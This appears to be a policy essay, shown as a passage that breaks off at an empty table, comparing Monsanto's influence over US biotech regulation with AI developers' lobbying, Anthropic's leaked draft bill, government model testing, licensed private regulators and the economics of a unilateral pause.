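- How did those preferences reach the regulator, for example through lobbying, White House pressure or the offer of a job?
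- What would a regulator who cared only about the public have done with the same evidence?

Whether industry captured the regulation is the hardest question, because the answer depends on how dangerous the crops are. A voluntary review will seem sensible to someone who thinks engineered corn is as safe as ordinary corn, and a favor to industry to someone who doubts it.

If companies captured an agency to weaken its rules, the rules would have been more lenient than those a public-spirited regulator would have set, and companies of all sizes should have liked them. If large companies captured it to raise their rivals' costs, the rules would have been stricter than a public-spirited regulator's, and small companies should have objected. A $5 million safety review, for example, would have equalled about 0.2 per cent of Monsanto's $2.47 billion in 1995 sales of crop protection and garden products,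 but it could have bankrupted a start-up.

### Monsanto's request for regulation

In late 1986 four executives from Monsanto, the leading company in agricultural biotechnology, visited Vice President George Bush at the White House and asked the government to regulate genetically modified food. Monsanto had no such food to sell yet. Leonard Guarraia, one of the four, recalled that "we bugged him for regulation."

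*Biotechnology Food*, a New York Times investigation by Eichenwald, Kolata and Petersen (2001), drew on confidential industry records, court documents and interviews. Monsanto executives hoped that federal rules would reassure a nervous public. According to the investigation, the company got the rules it wanted from three administrations, and got fewer rules when it later wanted them.

The visit cannot explain the framework, which the White House had already published in June 1986. But Monsanto had started lobbying earlier. At one meeting, William Ruckelshaus, then head of the EPA, doubted that his agency should regulate field tests. People who attended said he agreed to regulate them only after Monsanto's executives raised the prospect of congressional hearings on crops that make their own pesticides. This is unusually specific evidence of how a company influenced an agency, although the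 attendees were recalling the meeting about fifteen years later.

A strategy paper from October 1986 shows that Monsanto planned to build support among senior officials and get both parties to endorse biotechnology in their 1988 election platforms. The company also wanted environmental and consumer groups to advise it regularly. Most of this was ordinary lobbying, though the advisory role could have given Monsanto's critics some influence over the company.

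The government's decision to rely on existing laws may have helped Monsanto. A company with access to the White House could influence a policy written by officials more easily than a bill that needed a majority in both houses of Congress. Peck (2020) uses engineered organisms to ask whether the choice between regulating under old laws and passing new ones leaves enough room for democratic debate.

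Yet environmental groups were also demanding oversight in the 1980s, so the existence of regulation does not show whether the government was serving industry or its critics. Monsanto's influence in this period is well documented, but capture also means the public was left worse off. The best-known argument that the public was harmed comes from someone who thought the rules were too strict.

### Henry Miller's argument about small companies

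Henry Miller, who was responsible for biotechnology issues at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, told the New York Times that the agencies had done "exactly what big agribusiness has asked them to do". Opponents of engineered crops often quote this as an insider's admission that the rules were too weak. In the Genetic Literacy Project's *Lies, damn lies and genetic engineering*, Miller says he meant the opposite, because Monsanto had asked for more regulation.

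Miller had been saying so for years. In *BIO's 'Cooperation' With Regulators* (1995), he accused the Biotechnology Industry Organization (BIO), the trade association, of backing needless rules that kept small, innovative companies out of the market. He thought Monsanto, Ciba-Geigy and Pioneer Hi-Bred had too much influence over BIO. He gave more examples in a later book chapter, *Why Government Is the Problem (and What to Do about It)*.

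The best example concerns pest-resistant crops. In 1994 the EPA proposed to regulate the engineered varieties under pesticide law, although breeders had long produced pest-resistant plants by older methods without any such review. The next year, a proposal in Congress would have stopped the EPA from spending money to regulate whole crop plants that another agency already covered. BIO, an industry association, lobbied hard against the proposal, even though it would have removed an extra layer of regulation from its own members' products. The proposal survived a 210–210 vote in the House but was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

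Miller also says the EPA exempted a few seemingly arbitrary products, such as plants protected by a gene for a virus's outer coat. The exemptions helped companies whose research was well advanced, while smaller firms at an earlier stage still faced the new rules.

In *BIO Responds To Miller*, BIO's president, Feldbaum, called Miller's article full of half-truths. He said the EPA wanted to regulate only certain pesticidal substances that plants produce, not the plants themselves, and had spent five years on the proposal, with public meetings of its scientific advisers. This is a fair defence of how the EPA reached its proposal, but it does not address the cost to small companies.

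Miller infers the large companies' motive from who stood to gain. Their behaviour fits his explanation, but it also fits the one Monsanto's executives gave, that regulation would reassure customers. BIO's record on food also weakens his case. In 1993 it supported an FDA plan to make companies register new biotechnology foods before selling them. In January 1995, after Republicans had won Congress and begun asking critical questions, BIO withdrew its support and the FDA dropped the plan. If BIO had been determined to keep out small rivals, it would probably have fought for the FDA's rule, as it did for the EPA's.

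Miller notes that Monsanto, Pioneer and Ciba-Geigy bought all or part of several smaller firms, including Calgene. But companies buy each other for many reasons, including to get patents or reach more farmers. Figures on what the rules cost companies of different sizes would test his claim more directly, but he gives none. He was also defending the lighter approach of his own former agency.

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB, 2026), which advises Congress, says redundant reviews and inconsistent timelines discourage private investment in new crops. If so, Miller was right that the system is costly, but this doesn't show that anyone designed it to exclude competitors. Three agencies applying old laws can produce the same costs.

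### The FDA's 1992 policy

Earle Harbison, Monsanto's president, had expected to spend at least a decade winning over the public, but he retired in the early 1990s. Robert Shapiro, the new head of the company's agricultural division, abandoned the slow consultation with critics. Former executives told Eichenwald and colleagues that Shapiro used Monsanto's influence in Washington to get its crops to market sooner.

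On 26 May 1992 Vice President Dan Quayle announced the FDA's policy on food from new plant varieties. Under American law, a company needs FDA approval for a substance it adds to food unless experts generally recognize the substance as safe. The FDA presumed that this exception would cover most of what genetic engineers put into plants, such as DNA and proteins similar to ones people already eat. Each company decided whether the exception covered its own crop, and was supposed to apply for approval if it had added something substantially different from what was already in food.

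The FDA encouraged companies to consult it before selling a new crop but did not require them to. It asked for special labels only when a food differed in an important way, for instance by containing an unexpected allergen. It could still remove unsafe food from sale, and companies remained legally responsible for the safety of what they sold.

Some FDA scientists had objected while the agency was drafting the policy. Louis Pribyl, a microbiologist and one of 17 government scientists working on it, knew of studies in which adding genes to plants had unintentionally produced toxins. He called the claim that there would be no worrying side effects "the industry's pet idea" and said no data supported it. Gerald Guest, director of the FDA's centre for veterinary medicine, wrote that he and other scientists there saw good reason to require tests and a government review of every engineered food.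 Three toxicologists wanted a limited set of traditional toxicity tests.

The final policy closely matched what Monsanto wanted by then, and the White House had helped push it through. But Quayle presented it as part of a programme of "regulatory relief" for American business in general, and an administration that wanted lighter regulation everywhere might have adopted it without any lobbying.

In the 1980s, officials committed to deregulation accepted new rules when Monsanto asked for them. In 1992, officials of the same party removed obstacles at the company's request. Ideology explains the second decision well but not the first. Monsanto's influence could explain both, although its 1992 request was also easier to make.

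The memos show that some well-informed officials favored a stricter policy, but not how many of the 17 scientists agreed. An agency's leaders can also overrule staff for honest reasons. A federal court upheld the policy in 2000 after opponents sued. Judges usually defer to an agency on scientific questions, so the ruling established that the policy was lawful but is only weak evidence that it was wise.

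The policy did not serve the industry very well. Jeremy Rifkin, the activist who had sued over outdoor releases, used the absence of required tests and labels to recruit groups in more than 30 countries. He said mobilizing people would have been harder if the FDA had required both. Roger Salquist, who had run Calgene, asked how anyone could argue against labelling. Thomas Urban, a former head of Pioneer, thought Monsanto should have insisted on it. By 2001 European markets had banned the products. This doesn't refute the charge of capture, since a company can capture a regulator and still misjudge its own interests, but it does show that who ended up better off is unreliable evidence of capture.

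In January 2001 the FDA proposed requiring companies to notify it before selling an engineered food. It never finalized the rule, and consultation is still voluntary.

### Michael Taylor and the revolving door

Many accounts of the FDA's 1992 policy on engineered food focus on Michael Taylor, a lawyer who became the best-known example of the revolving door, the movement of staff between a regulator and the firms it regulates. Taylor began his career at the FDA in the 1970s and then joined a law firm that represented Monsanto. He returned to the FDA in 1991 as deputy commissioner for policy and held that post when the agency issued the policy. He then worked at the USDA before becoming a vice president at Monsanto. In 2009 he went back to the FDA and later ran its food programme.

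Meghani and Kuzma (2010), in *The "Revolving Door" between Regulatory Agencies and Industry*, note that Taylor, who had worked as a lawyer for Monsanto, helped draft the FDA's policy on the company's growth hormone for dairy cows. Members of Congress asked the General Accounting Office to investigate him and two other FDA employees over the hormone. The office reported in 1994 that it had found no conflicting financial interests in the drug's approval and only one minor departure from FDA rules that had since been replaced.

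That finding clears the three of breaking financial rules, but it could not establish whether Taylor's years representing food and agriculture companies had affected his judgement, as most of his critics suspect. His record elsewhere counts slightly in his favour. At the USDA in 1994, he declared a dangerous strain of *E. coli* illegal in ground beef over the meat industry's objections. But Monsanto, his former client, did not sell ground beef, so the decision is weak evidence of how he treated the company.

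The available evidence does not show that Taylor changed any decision about the 1992 policy. The White House was already pressing for light regulation, and other senior officials favoured it. Taylor's career is a reason to look for capture, but it does not establish capture without a draft or memo showing that he steered the FDA towards something it would not otherwise have done.

Meghani and Kuzma list other officials with similar careers. Ann Veneman, who became secretary of agriculture in 2001, had served on the board of Calgene. Linda Fisher was an executive at Monsanto before becoming deputy administrator of the EPA. Miller describes her overseeing the EPA's policy on pest-resistant plants under the first President Bush, before she joined Monsanto. The paper cites a report that more than a dozen other senior USDA officials had ties to the industry while the department was making important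 decisions about engineered crops.

Federal employees may not handle matters in which they have a financial interest. They are also supposed to avoid the appearance of partiality in cases involving an employer they left within the past year. Meghani and Kuzma point out that approving a new technology usually takes several years, so an official can wait out the year and still take part in the decision.

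They see three separate problems with people moving between government and industry: industry may bias the agency's decisions, the public may distrust even unbiased ones, and companies get a voice inside the agency that other groups are not guaranteed. Only the first requires proof that somebody changed a decision. They still reject a ban on such moves, partly because people should be free to change jobs and partly because agencies need the knowledge these people bring. They would rather give a more varied group of people a say in each review.

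Some defenders of the revolving door even argue that regulators who hope for a private job may enforce the law more aggressively, and that companies with former regulators on staff comply better (CLS Blue Sky Blog, *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, 2025). Researchers can use data to study whether either happens at the USDA.

### What studies of USDA approvals found

The USDA records when a company applies to plant an engineered crop and when it gets permission. *Caught in the Revolving Door* (Katic and Kim, 2023) used such dates to test whether companies got faster approvals when they hired USDA officials as lobbyists. Approvals were faster only shortly before an official left to become a lobbyist on the company's own staff, not afterward.

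Companies got faster approvals while the officials they later hired still worked for the government, which fits the idea that officials favour a future employer. If the companies had benefited from a former official's expertise or contacts, approvals should have sped up after the official joined them.

In an earlier version of the analysis, which covered a wider range of company jobs, the researchers traced the careers of 252 senior USDA officials who served between 1995 and 2010. They found only seven who had come from a company developing engineered crops or later joined one. They then examined 4,603 applications for field trials from 1998 to 2006.

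| Company's connection to the USDA | Change in time to approval |
|---|---|
| A USDA official who would later join the company | About 7 days faster |
| A USDA official who used to work for the company | About 2.5 days faster |
| A former USDA official now on the company's staff | No clear benefit |

The average application took about 35 days. In *Lords of the Harvest*, Hiatt and Park (2013) estimated that each day of delay could cost Monsanto up to $2 million per crop, so saving a week might be worth up to $14 million.

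The researchers also found that companies with a history of slow approvals were more likely to form these connections. They adjusted for this statistically because a company's earlier delays could otherwise have distorted the comparison. But there were only seven officials, and Monsanto alone submitted 78 per cent of the applications. Other changes at Monsanto in those years, such as better preparation of its paperwork, could explain part of the difference.

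The study also measured the speed of approval rather than safety. The USDA eventually approved about 96 per cent of the applications, whether or not the applicant had a connection. A quick approval might mean that officials skipped a necessary check, or only that they processed a routine application ahead of others. Processing it early would be unfair to competitors but would not put the public at greater risk.

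Hiatt and Park also studied the USDA's approvals, but looked for a less direct kind of influence by asking how the department responded to assessments by powerful outside groups and other agencies. They argue that agencies worry about losing legitimacy, so they pay attention to people who can protect them from criticism. They found that these assessments affected approvals, and that the effect varied with the kind of threat the USDA faced.

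A company may do better by winning over a farmers' group or another agency than by trying to influence the USDA in private, because outside support makes approval easier for the USDA to defend. But that support can also be useful evidence about a crop, so a regulator that considers it is not necessarily captured.

### The reply that light rules fitted the science

Defenders of the 1992 policy say it matched what most experts believed about the risk. An article published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organization, cites a 1982 analysis by the World Health Organization's European office, which concluded that existing methods could assess and manage the risks of genetic modification. The article also argues that people have altered crops genetically for thousands of years and that recombinant DNA is simply a more precise way of doing it.

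Later evidence has mostly supported the policy's defenders on safety. In 2016 a committee of the National Academies reviewed the research on engineered crops and found no substantiated evidence that foods made from them were riskier to eat than conventional ones. This weakens the claim that capture exposed Americans to dangerous food. If an unbiased regulator in 1992 could reasonably have expected that result, the policy may have been correct even though industry wanted it.

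A good average record does not answer Pribyl's complaint, which was about the data available at the time. It also does not mean that every new crop is safe, since each one contains a different change. In 2002 the General Accounting Office reported that experts considered companies' safety tests on engineered foods adequate, but that the FDA could improve how it evaluated them.

Jaffe (2017), writing for the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, wants Congress to require FDA approval before a company can sell an engineered food. The approval process would be open, and the public could take part. At present, the FDA does not give its own opinion that a crop is safe, even after a company has completed a consultation. Jaffe argues that requiring approval would increase both safety and public confidence.

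A middle option was to require every company to notify the FDA and submit its data, without requiring formal approval. Most developers already consulted the agency, so the rule would have added little cost, and it would have protected the public against the occasional developer that did not. The FDA proposed roughly this in 1993 and again in 2001. Its failure to adopt the idea is easier to criticize than its decision not to regulate every engineered food as strictly as a new drug.

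### Field trials and the StarLink recall

Even if engineered food is safe, that does not excuse the weaknesses in the USDA's supervision of field trials. In December 2005 the USDA's inspector general reported that the department lacked basic information about some trials, including where companies had planted the crops and what happened to them afterwards. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, said the agencies could do more to coordinate their work and monitor engineered crops.

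An agency that loses track of experiments fails the public whether or not a company wants it to. Industry capture could explain the failure, but so could a staff shortage or a belief that the crops were harmless. Neither report established that companies had persuaded the USDA to neglect its oversight.

The worst public failure involved the EPA. In 1998 it licensed StarLink, a corn that makes its own insecticide, only for animal feed and industrial use. It did not approve the corn for human food because its scientists could not rule out that the insecticidal protein would cause allergies. The agency relied on the developer, Aventis, to make sure farmers kept StarLink separate from other corn.

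In September 2000 campaigners announced that they had found StarLink, an engineered corn not approved for human food, in taco shells. Kraft recalled the shells, and many other recalls followed. The University of Western Ontario's *Genetically Modified Food/Crops*, an index of news coverage, lists a Washington Post report from March 2001 that the corn had turned up in 430 million bushels. Federal health investigators tested people who thought StarLink had made them ill and found no evidence that the corn's engineered protein had caused an allergic reaction.

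The EPA approved StarLink corn for animal feed but refused to approve it for food, so the failure was in enforcing a compulsory restriction, although the case is often used as proof that the FDA's voluntary policy failed. Grain from different farms mixes in trucks and silos, and the EPA should have doubted that one company could keep a variety separate all the way to the mill. Approving the corn for feed gave Aventis sales it would have lost if the EPA had waited for an answer about allergies. That fits capture and poor judgement about how farmers handle corn equally well, and there is no comparable evidence of how the company influenced the agency.

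### The court ruling against the USDA's 2020 rule

In 2020 the USDA rewrote its crop regulations for the first time in more than thirty years, exempting plants with certain genetic changes that conventional breeding could have produced. Developers could decide for themselves that a plant qualified, and could ask the USDA to confirm it. Farming and environmental groups sued. On 2 December 2024 a federal judge in California struck down the whole rule because the USDA had not adequately justified the exemptions, and the older regulations came back into force.

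Miller complained in *The Media and I* that the ruling had pushed American agriculture back into the 1980s, but in one respect its effect was milder. The Breakthrough Institute's *Some Biotechnology Product Reviews Have Gotten Faster, Despite Changing Regulations* found that the USDA has since confirmed many developers' exemptions even faster than it did under the 2020 rule. Developers still ask for exemption letters because an official answer reassures customers and trading partners, much the same reason Monsanto's executives gave for wanting regulation in 1986.

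The judge decided that the USDA had explained itself badly, but did not find that it had served industry. The quality of the explanation doesn't settle whether the agency was captured, because an agency can give poor reasons for a sound rule and a captured agency can employ excellent lawyers. The case is better evidence that industry's power was limited, since many of the companies liked the rule and their opponents got a court to remove it.

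Kuzma (2022), in *Governance of Gene-edited Plants*, offers an explanation other than capture that also accounts for industry's defeats. She describes American crop policy as a long contest between coalitions that held different beliefs and disagreed even about which issues regulators should consider. Unexpected events gave one side or the other a chance to change the rules. On this account, industry won in 1992 and lost in 2024. But the two explanations overlap, because a coalition with better access to the White House will win more often, and much of the evidence about Monsanto concerns such access.

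### Which claims the evidence supports

| Claim | Verdict | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Monsanto sought federal regulation and helped to shape it | Shown | Its own executives and documents confirm it |
| The 1992 policy gave the industry what it then wanted | Shown | The content of the policy and the accounts of former executives agree |
| Companies got faster USDA approvals shortly before hiring an official | Shown as a pattern | The cause is less certain, and few officials were involved |
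| The FDA would have been stricter in 1992 without industry's influence | Plausible | Some staff wanted tests, but the White House had its own reasons to refuse |
| Large companies backed heavy rules in order to hurt small ones | Plausible | They backed the rules, but may have wanted to reassure the public |
| Taylor's ties to Monsanto changed the 1992 policy | Unsupported | Nobody has identified a decision that he changed |
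| Capture led agencies to approve food that harmed people | Unsupported | Reviews have found no such harm |

The evidence is stronger for industry influence than for full capture, because people still disagree about what the public interest required. Successive drafts of the 1992 policy, with a record of who asked for each change, could raise or lower confidence in the fourth claim. Assessing the fifth requires data on the compliance costs of small crop companies in the 1990s, including those that gave up before they had a product.

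## Whether AI developers are shaping rules in their own favour

Critics accuse AI developers, as they accused Monsanto, of seeking rules too expensive for smaller rivals, or of using money and access to keep binding rules weak. A developer could do both, for example by supporting costly paperwork while opposing any power to block its models. Judging these accusations requires knowing what developers have asked for and who would bear the cost.

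### What the developers have asked for

On 30 November 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for limits on their industry within hours of each other. Anthropic's chief executive made the most detailed proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace for frontier models in general. He rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable.

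*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Amodei also suggested letting the government block training or releases. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold.

| Request | Who has made it | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
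| Risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside companies | Anthropic | Large developers, including Anthropic |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help build the next | Anthropic | Developers that rely most on AI for their research |
| Limits on how far AI may surpass people | OpenAI | The developers closest to the limit |
| Tighter controls on chips for China | Anthropic | Chinese developers and American chip makers |
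| Federal protection from some state laws | OpenAI in 2025, and Anthropic in a leaked draft bill | States, and residents who would lose stronger protection |

The first three requests would mostly burden the companies making them and rivals of similar size. Chip controls, however, would hold back competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei supports three bills meant to restrain China in this way. He gives a security reason, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He may well believe it, but Anthropic would also gain commercially if Chinese developers fell behind.

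### David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that evaluations and audits are fixed costs that a large developer with a single family of models can absorb. He said they would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Developers can answer the charge that they are shaping rules in their own favour by proposing to exempt small companies. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June, proposes covering only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up that adapts small models for law firms would be exempt. The FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress,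 also sets different duties for developers of different sizes, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

If the final law keeps thresholds like these, Sacks's argument is weak when applied to start-ups but stronger for mid-sized challengers. If the required evaluations cost $5 million a year, for example, they would take up 1 per cent of revenue for a developer earning $500 million, but only 0.01 per cent for one earning $50 billion.

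According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, start-ups also dispute that revenue thresholds spare them compliance costs. They could still pay indirectly, for instance if customers began to expect the same evaluations from every supplier.

Exemptions also carry safety risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and strip of safeguards. A law that exempts small developers may miss some of the danger, but covering them would strengthen Sacks's case.

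Sacks had made a different objection in September, when he asked why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down (reported in Bolt (2026), *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). Amodei answers that only a law can make every developer comply. Anthropic has also started following parts of its proposal, such as letting evaluators work inside the company. This counts somewhat in its favour, because a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have little reason to accept the burden first.

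The developers have also had much less success than Monsanto, which got the rules it wanted from three administrations. Eleven weeks after Amodei first called for a slowdown in September, Congress had passed nothing and the companies had signed only a voluntary accord at the White House. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials were losing patience with AI leaders and saw them as a political liability. The developers may still be trying to capture the government, but they have not done so if they cannot get their proposals adopted.

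### Anthropic's leaked bill

The best evidence for the opposite charge, that developers want weak rules, is a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Politico* published the draft on 16 October, and *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its main terms.

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe, with damage and casualty thresholds that matched California's. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

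Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that evaluators could certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks. The draft also required the court to weigh the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that it did not require the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. A judge would probably consider that harm anyway when deciding whether the risk was real, but the wording still favours the developer.

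The draft was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim credits it with good provisions on company security and with ways of handling models that escape containment or automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act is also not a neutral standard of what the public needs. When its sponsors released an early version in June, a safety group said that version did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

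Anthropic's own statements are a better standard, because they show what the company said in public before and after the leak.

| Subject | Anthropic's framework, June | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Published standards, and possibly licences | Evaluators register and certify themselves | Independent audits, and evaluators inside companies |
| Blocking a model | Several options, from agency orders to lawsuits | Only a federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Government power to block training or releases |
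| State laws | Override them narrowly, and only in exchange for a rigorous federal law | Override state laws on frontier AI, and stop states suspending models | Leave states free to go further in most areas |

On all three subjects, the private draft was easier on developers than the public statements were. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft as a translation of the June framework into legislative language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had shared it with only a few congressional offices and that it did not include everything the company wanted. He also said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

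His defence is partly right, because the June framework listed court approval as one way to restrain an agency and left many choices open. But Anthropic's staff then made those choices in the company's favour, in a text that lawmakers might have used as a starting point. Mowshowitz thinks offering such a weak starting point was itself a bad sign.

Hashim suggests that Anthropic may have wanted protection from arbitrary officials rather than profit, since the executive branch had already acted against it that summer. This would explain the requirement for a court hearing. It is a much poorer explanation for letting evaluators certify themselves, which protects a developer from strict review far more than from officials.

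### Lobbying and election spending

Companies have also spent heavily on politics, though they have not all backed the same side. According to federal disclosures, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic spent $720,000, up from $280,000. Meta spent about $24 million, but it lobbies on many subjects besides AI.

Election funding soon far exceeded what the two younger companies had spent on lobbying. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a campaign group that can raise unlimited sums, with more than $100 million in commitments. The group wants a single national policy instead of separate state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates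 who favour AI safeguards. These early sums are a better guide to the donors' intentions than to the groups' final spending.

Brockman, OpenAI's president, used his own money, not the company's, to help fund a campaign against a state safety law. Fifteen months later, he and Altman called for shared limits on AI. He may have changed his mind as the technology advanced, or he may prefer federal limits to state ones. If he now wants binding limits, his future donations should go to candidates who would vote for them.

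Opponents of state regulation have won some important contests. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later California adopted the milder SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, although it would have preferred federal rules. The veto is consistent with the charge that companies weaken laws, but Newsom said he vetoed the bill because it singled out the largest models without considering how people used them.

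Other efforts failed. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. That summer Republicans in Congress tried to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, without any federal rules to replace state laws. Amodei publicly opposed the plan, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. New York and Illinois have since passed laws of their own.

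AI developers do not lobby as a single bloc. A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as at odds with other big technology companies over the proposal. Disagreement makes it harder for the industry to control a legislature, but one company can still shape a law so that it suits that company better than it suits its rivals.

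Developers may gain from warning about their own models even if no law follows. *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Hürriyet Daily News, connects the warnings with the midterm elections and with the money that developers and their investors could make from stock market listings. Calling a model dangerous also implies that it is powerful, which may interest investors, though a danger serious enough to stop its release would probably worry them.

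### The government's unpublished tests

While Congress debated, the Trump administration issued an executive order in June 2026 calling for a voluntary framework for checking the most advanced models. The framework would give the government access to them up to 30 days before companies released them. The order said it created no licensing requirement.

Companies had less choice than this suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, laws restricting what companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, meaning that companies need permission in practice even though no law says so.

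The federal government took Anthropic's best products off the market for nearly three weeks, which is strong evidence that leading developers do not simply control it. The technology industry had bet heavily on Trump's original hands-off approach, and *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes it as reeling from the change. Some people in the industry even longed for the style of regulation under President Biden.

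But an agency that can act against one company can also favour another. Heath (2026) argues in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the executive order relies on broad discretion and tries to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. In ordinary rulemaking, an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains its decision, and companies can challenge the result in court. Officials with more discretion can respond faster to a dangerous model, but they can also more easily reward companies they like.

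Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. The administration had not published its testing framework when Conner wrote in October, and was still refusing to release information about it in early November. Conner notes that outsiders do not know which models the framework covers, who has seen it, or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The government has a good reason to hide some test questions, since a developer could train a model to pass them, but this does not justify keeping the criteria and results secret.

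Researchers could study companies' influence at the USDA because the department recorded the dates of crop applications and approvals. If officials clear one developer's model in five days and another's in thirty, outsiders can't tell whether the second model was more dangerous or the first company had better connections. A public list of submission dates, decisions and conditions would let researchers begin to check for influence without revealing the tests.

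### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have described one proposed remedy, in which private bodies regulate developers. The government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators that can achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The government checks the regulators and can withdraw the licence of any that is too lax.

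Private regulators could suit AI because they can usually hire experts and change their methods faster than a government agency can. Having several would also make it harder for a developer to influence them all. But if developers choose and pay their regulators, a strict one may lose its customers. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate mortgage investments and many of the investments given top ratings failed.

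The problem is worse in AI because a private regulator would have so few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. A private regulator serving all five might lose a fifth of its income if one left. The institute argues that, with so few developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. But government testers would need enough staff. The institute criticizes one plan for mandatory government tests because it would let a developer release its model if the testers missed their deadline.

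Anthropic's June framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies look for the most generous evaluator. It suggests that the government rate evaluators, and that highly rated ones be assigned to developers at random in high-stakes cases. Developers could pay into a common fund instead of paying an evaluator directly. These measures would fix much of the incentive problem, but they would not help if developers captured the agency that issues the licences.

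Another risk is giving legal protection to companies that pass certification. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, would originally have given developers certified by a private body a defence against some lawsuits. Developers would then have had even more reason to seek a lenient certifier. Amodei says that following AI safety law should not protect companies from liability, one of the clearest cases of a developer turning down an advantage that regulation could bring.

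### How to tell self-serving support from public-spirited support

A developer's support for a rule is more convincing if the rule would hurt it more than its rivals. Amodei's proposed waiting period could pass this test. It would hurt Anthropic a lot if the company gained more than others from using its models to build their successors, but it could help Anthropic if a rival were about to overtake it. The developers' internal records of how much AI speeds up their research would help to show which is true.

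Another test is whether a company still supports a rule once the rule might pass. The biotechnology trade association BIO, for example, dropped its support for registering engineered foods after Congress changed hands. AI developers have so far called for strong federal rules when Congress was unlikely to pass them, so they have risked little by doing so. If a bill gets close to a vote, the amendments they request will be better evidence of their position than their essays.

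Anthropic's promised revision of its draft bill will be an earlier test of its motives. If the company is mainly worried about arbitrary officials, it should keep the court hearing but accept strict licensing for evaluators and let states pass stricter rules. If it mainly wants to avoid strict oversight, it will probably fix the most criticized wording but still let evaluators certify themselves.

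## Whether competing AI companies can pause

Most of what Amodei wants from Congress would bind every frontier developer. Until Congress acts, a developer that wants to stop has to stop alone or persuade its rivals to stop too. Scientists paused in 1974, when they had nothing to sell, and Berg later warned that it is too late to agree on rules once corporate scientists dominate a field. If he is right, a pause is easiest before there are products and unlikely once rivals have revenue at stake.

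Biotechnology offers little direct evidence about whether competing companies with revenue can pause, because the recombinant DNA moratorium ended before any company was selling a genetically engineered drug. The closest cases involve people who broke or avoided rules in a hurry, such as the San Francisco researchers who used an uncertified plasmid while racing to clone the insulin gene. AI developers' behaviour since 2023 is better evidence.

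### When a developer would pause alone

A developer that considers only its own interests will pause alone if

*H* + *P* > *L*

- *H* is the harm it expects to avoid for itself: the reduction in the chance of an accident, multiplied by what the accident would cost the developer.
- *P* is the penalty it expects for continuing, such as a fine, a lawsuit or the disapproval of colleagues.
- *L* is the profit it expects to lose by pausing, including profit in later years.

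*H* leaves out harm to anyone outside the company. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so an accident that costs the public $2 trillion may count for no more in this calculation than one that only bankrupts the company. Leaders who care about the public will pause more readily than the inequality predicts.

The figures below are invented, and for the laboratory they put a price on things like delayed papers.

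| | A laboratory in 1974, pausing for seven months | A developer in 2026, pausing alone for six months |
|---|---|---|
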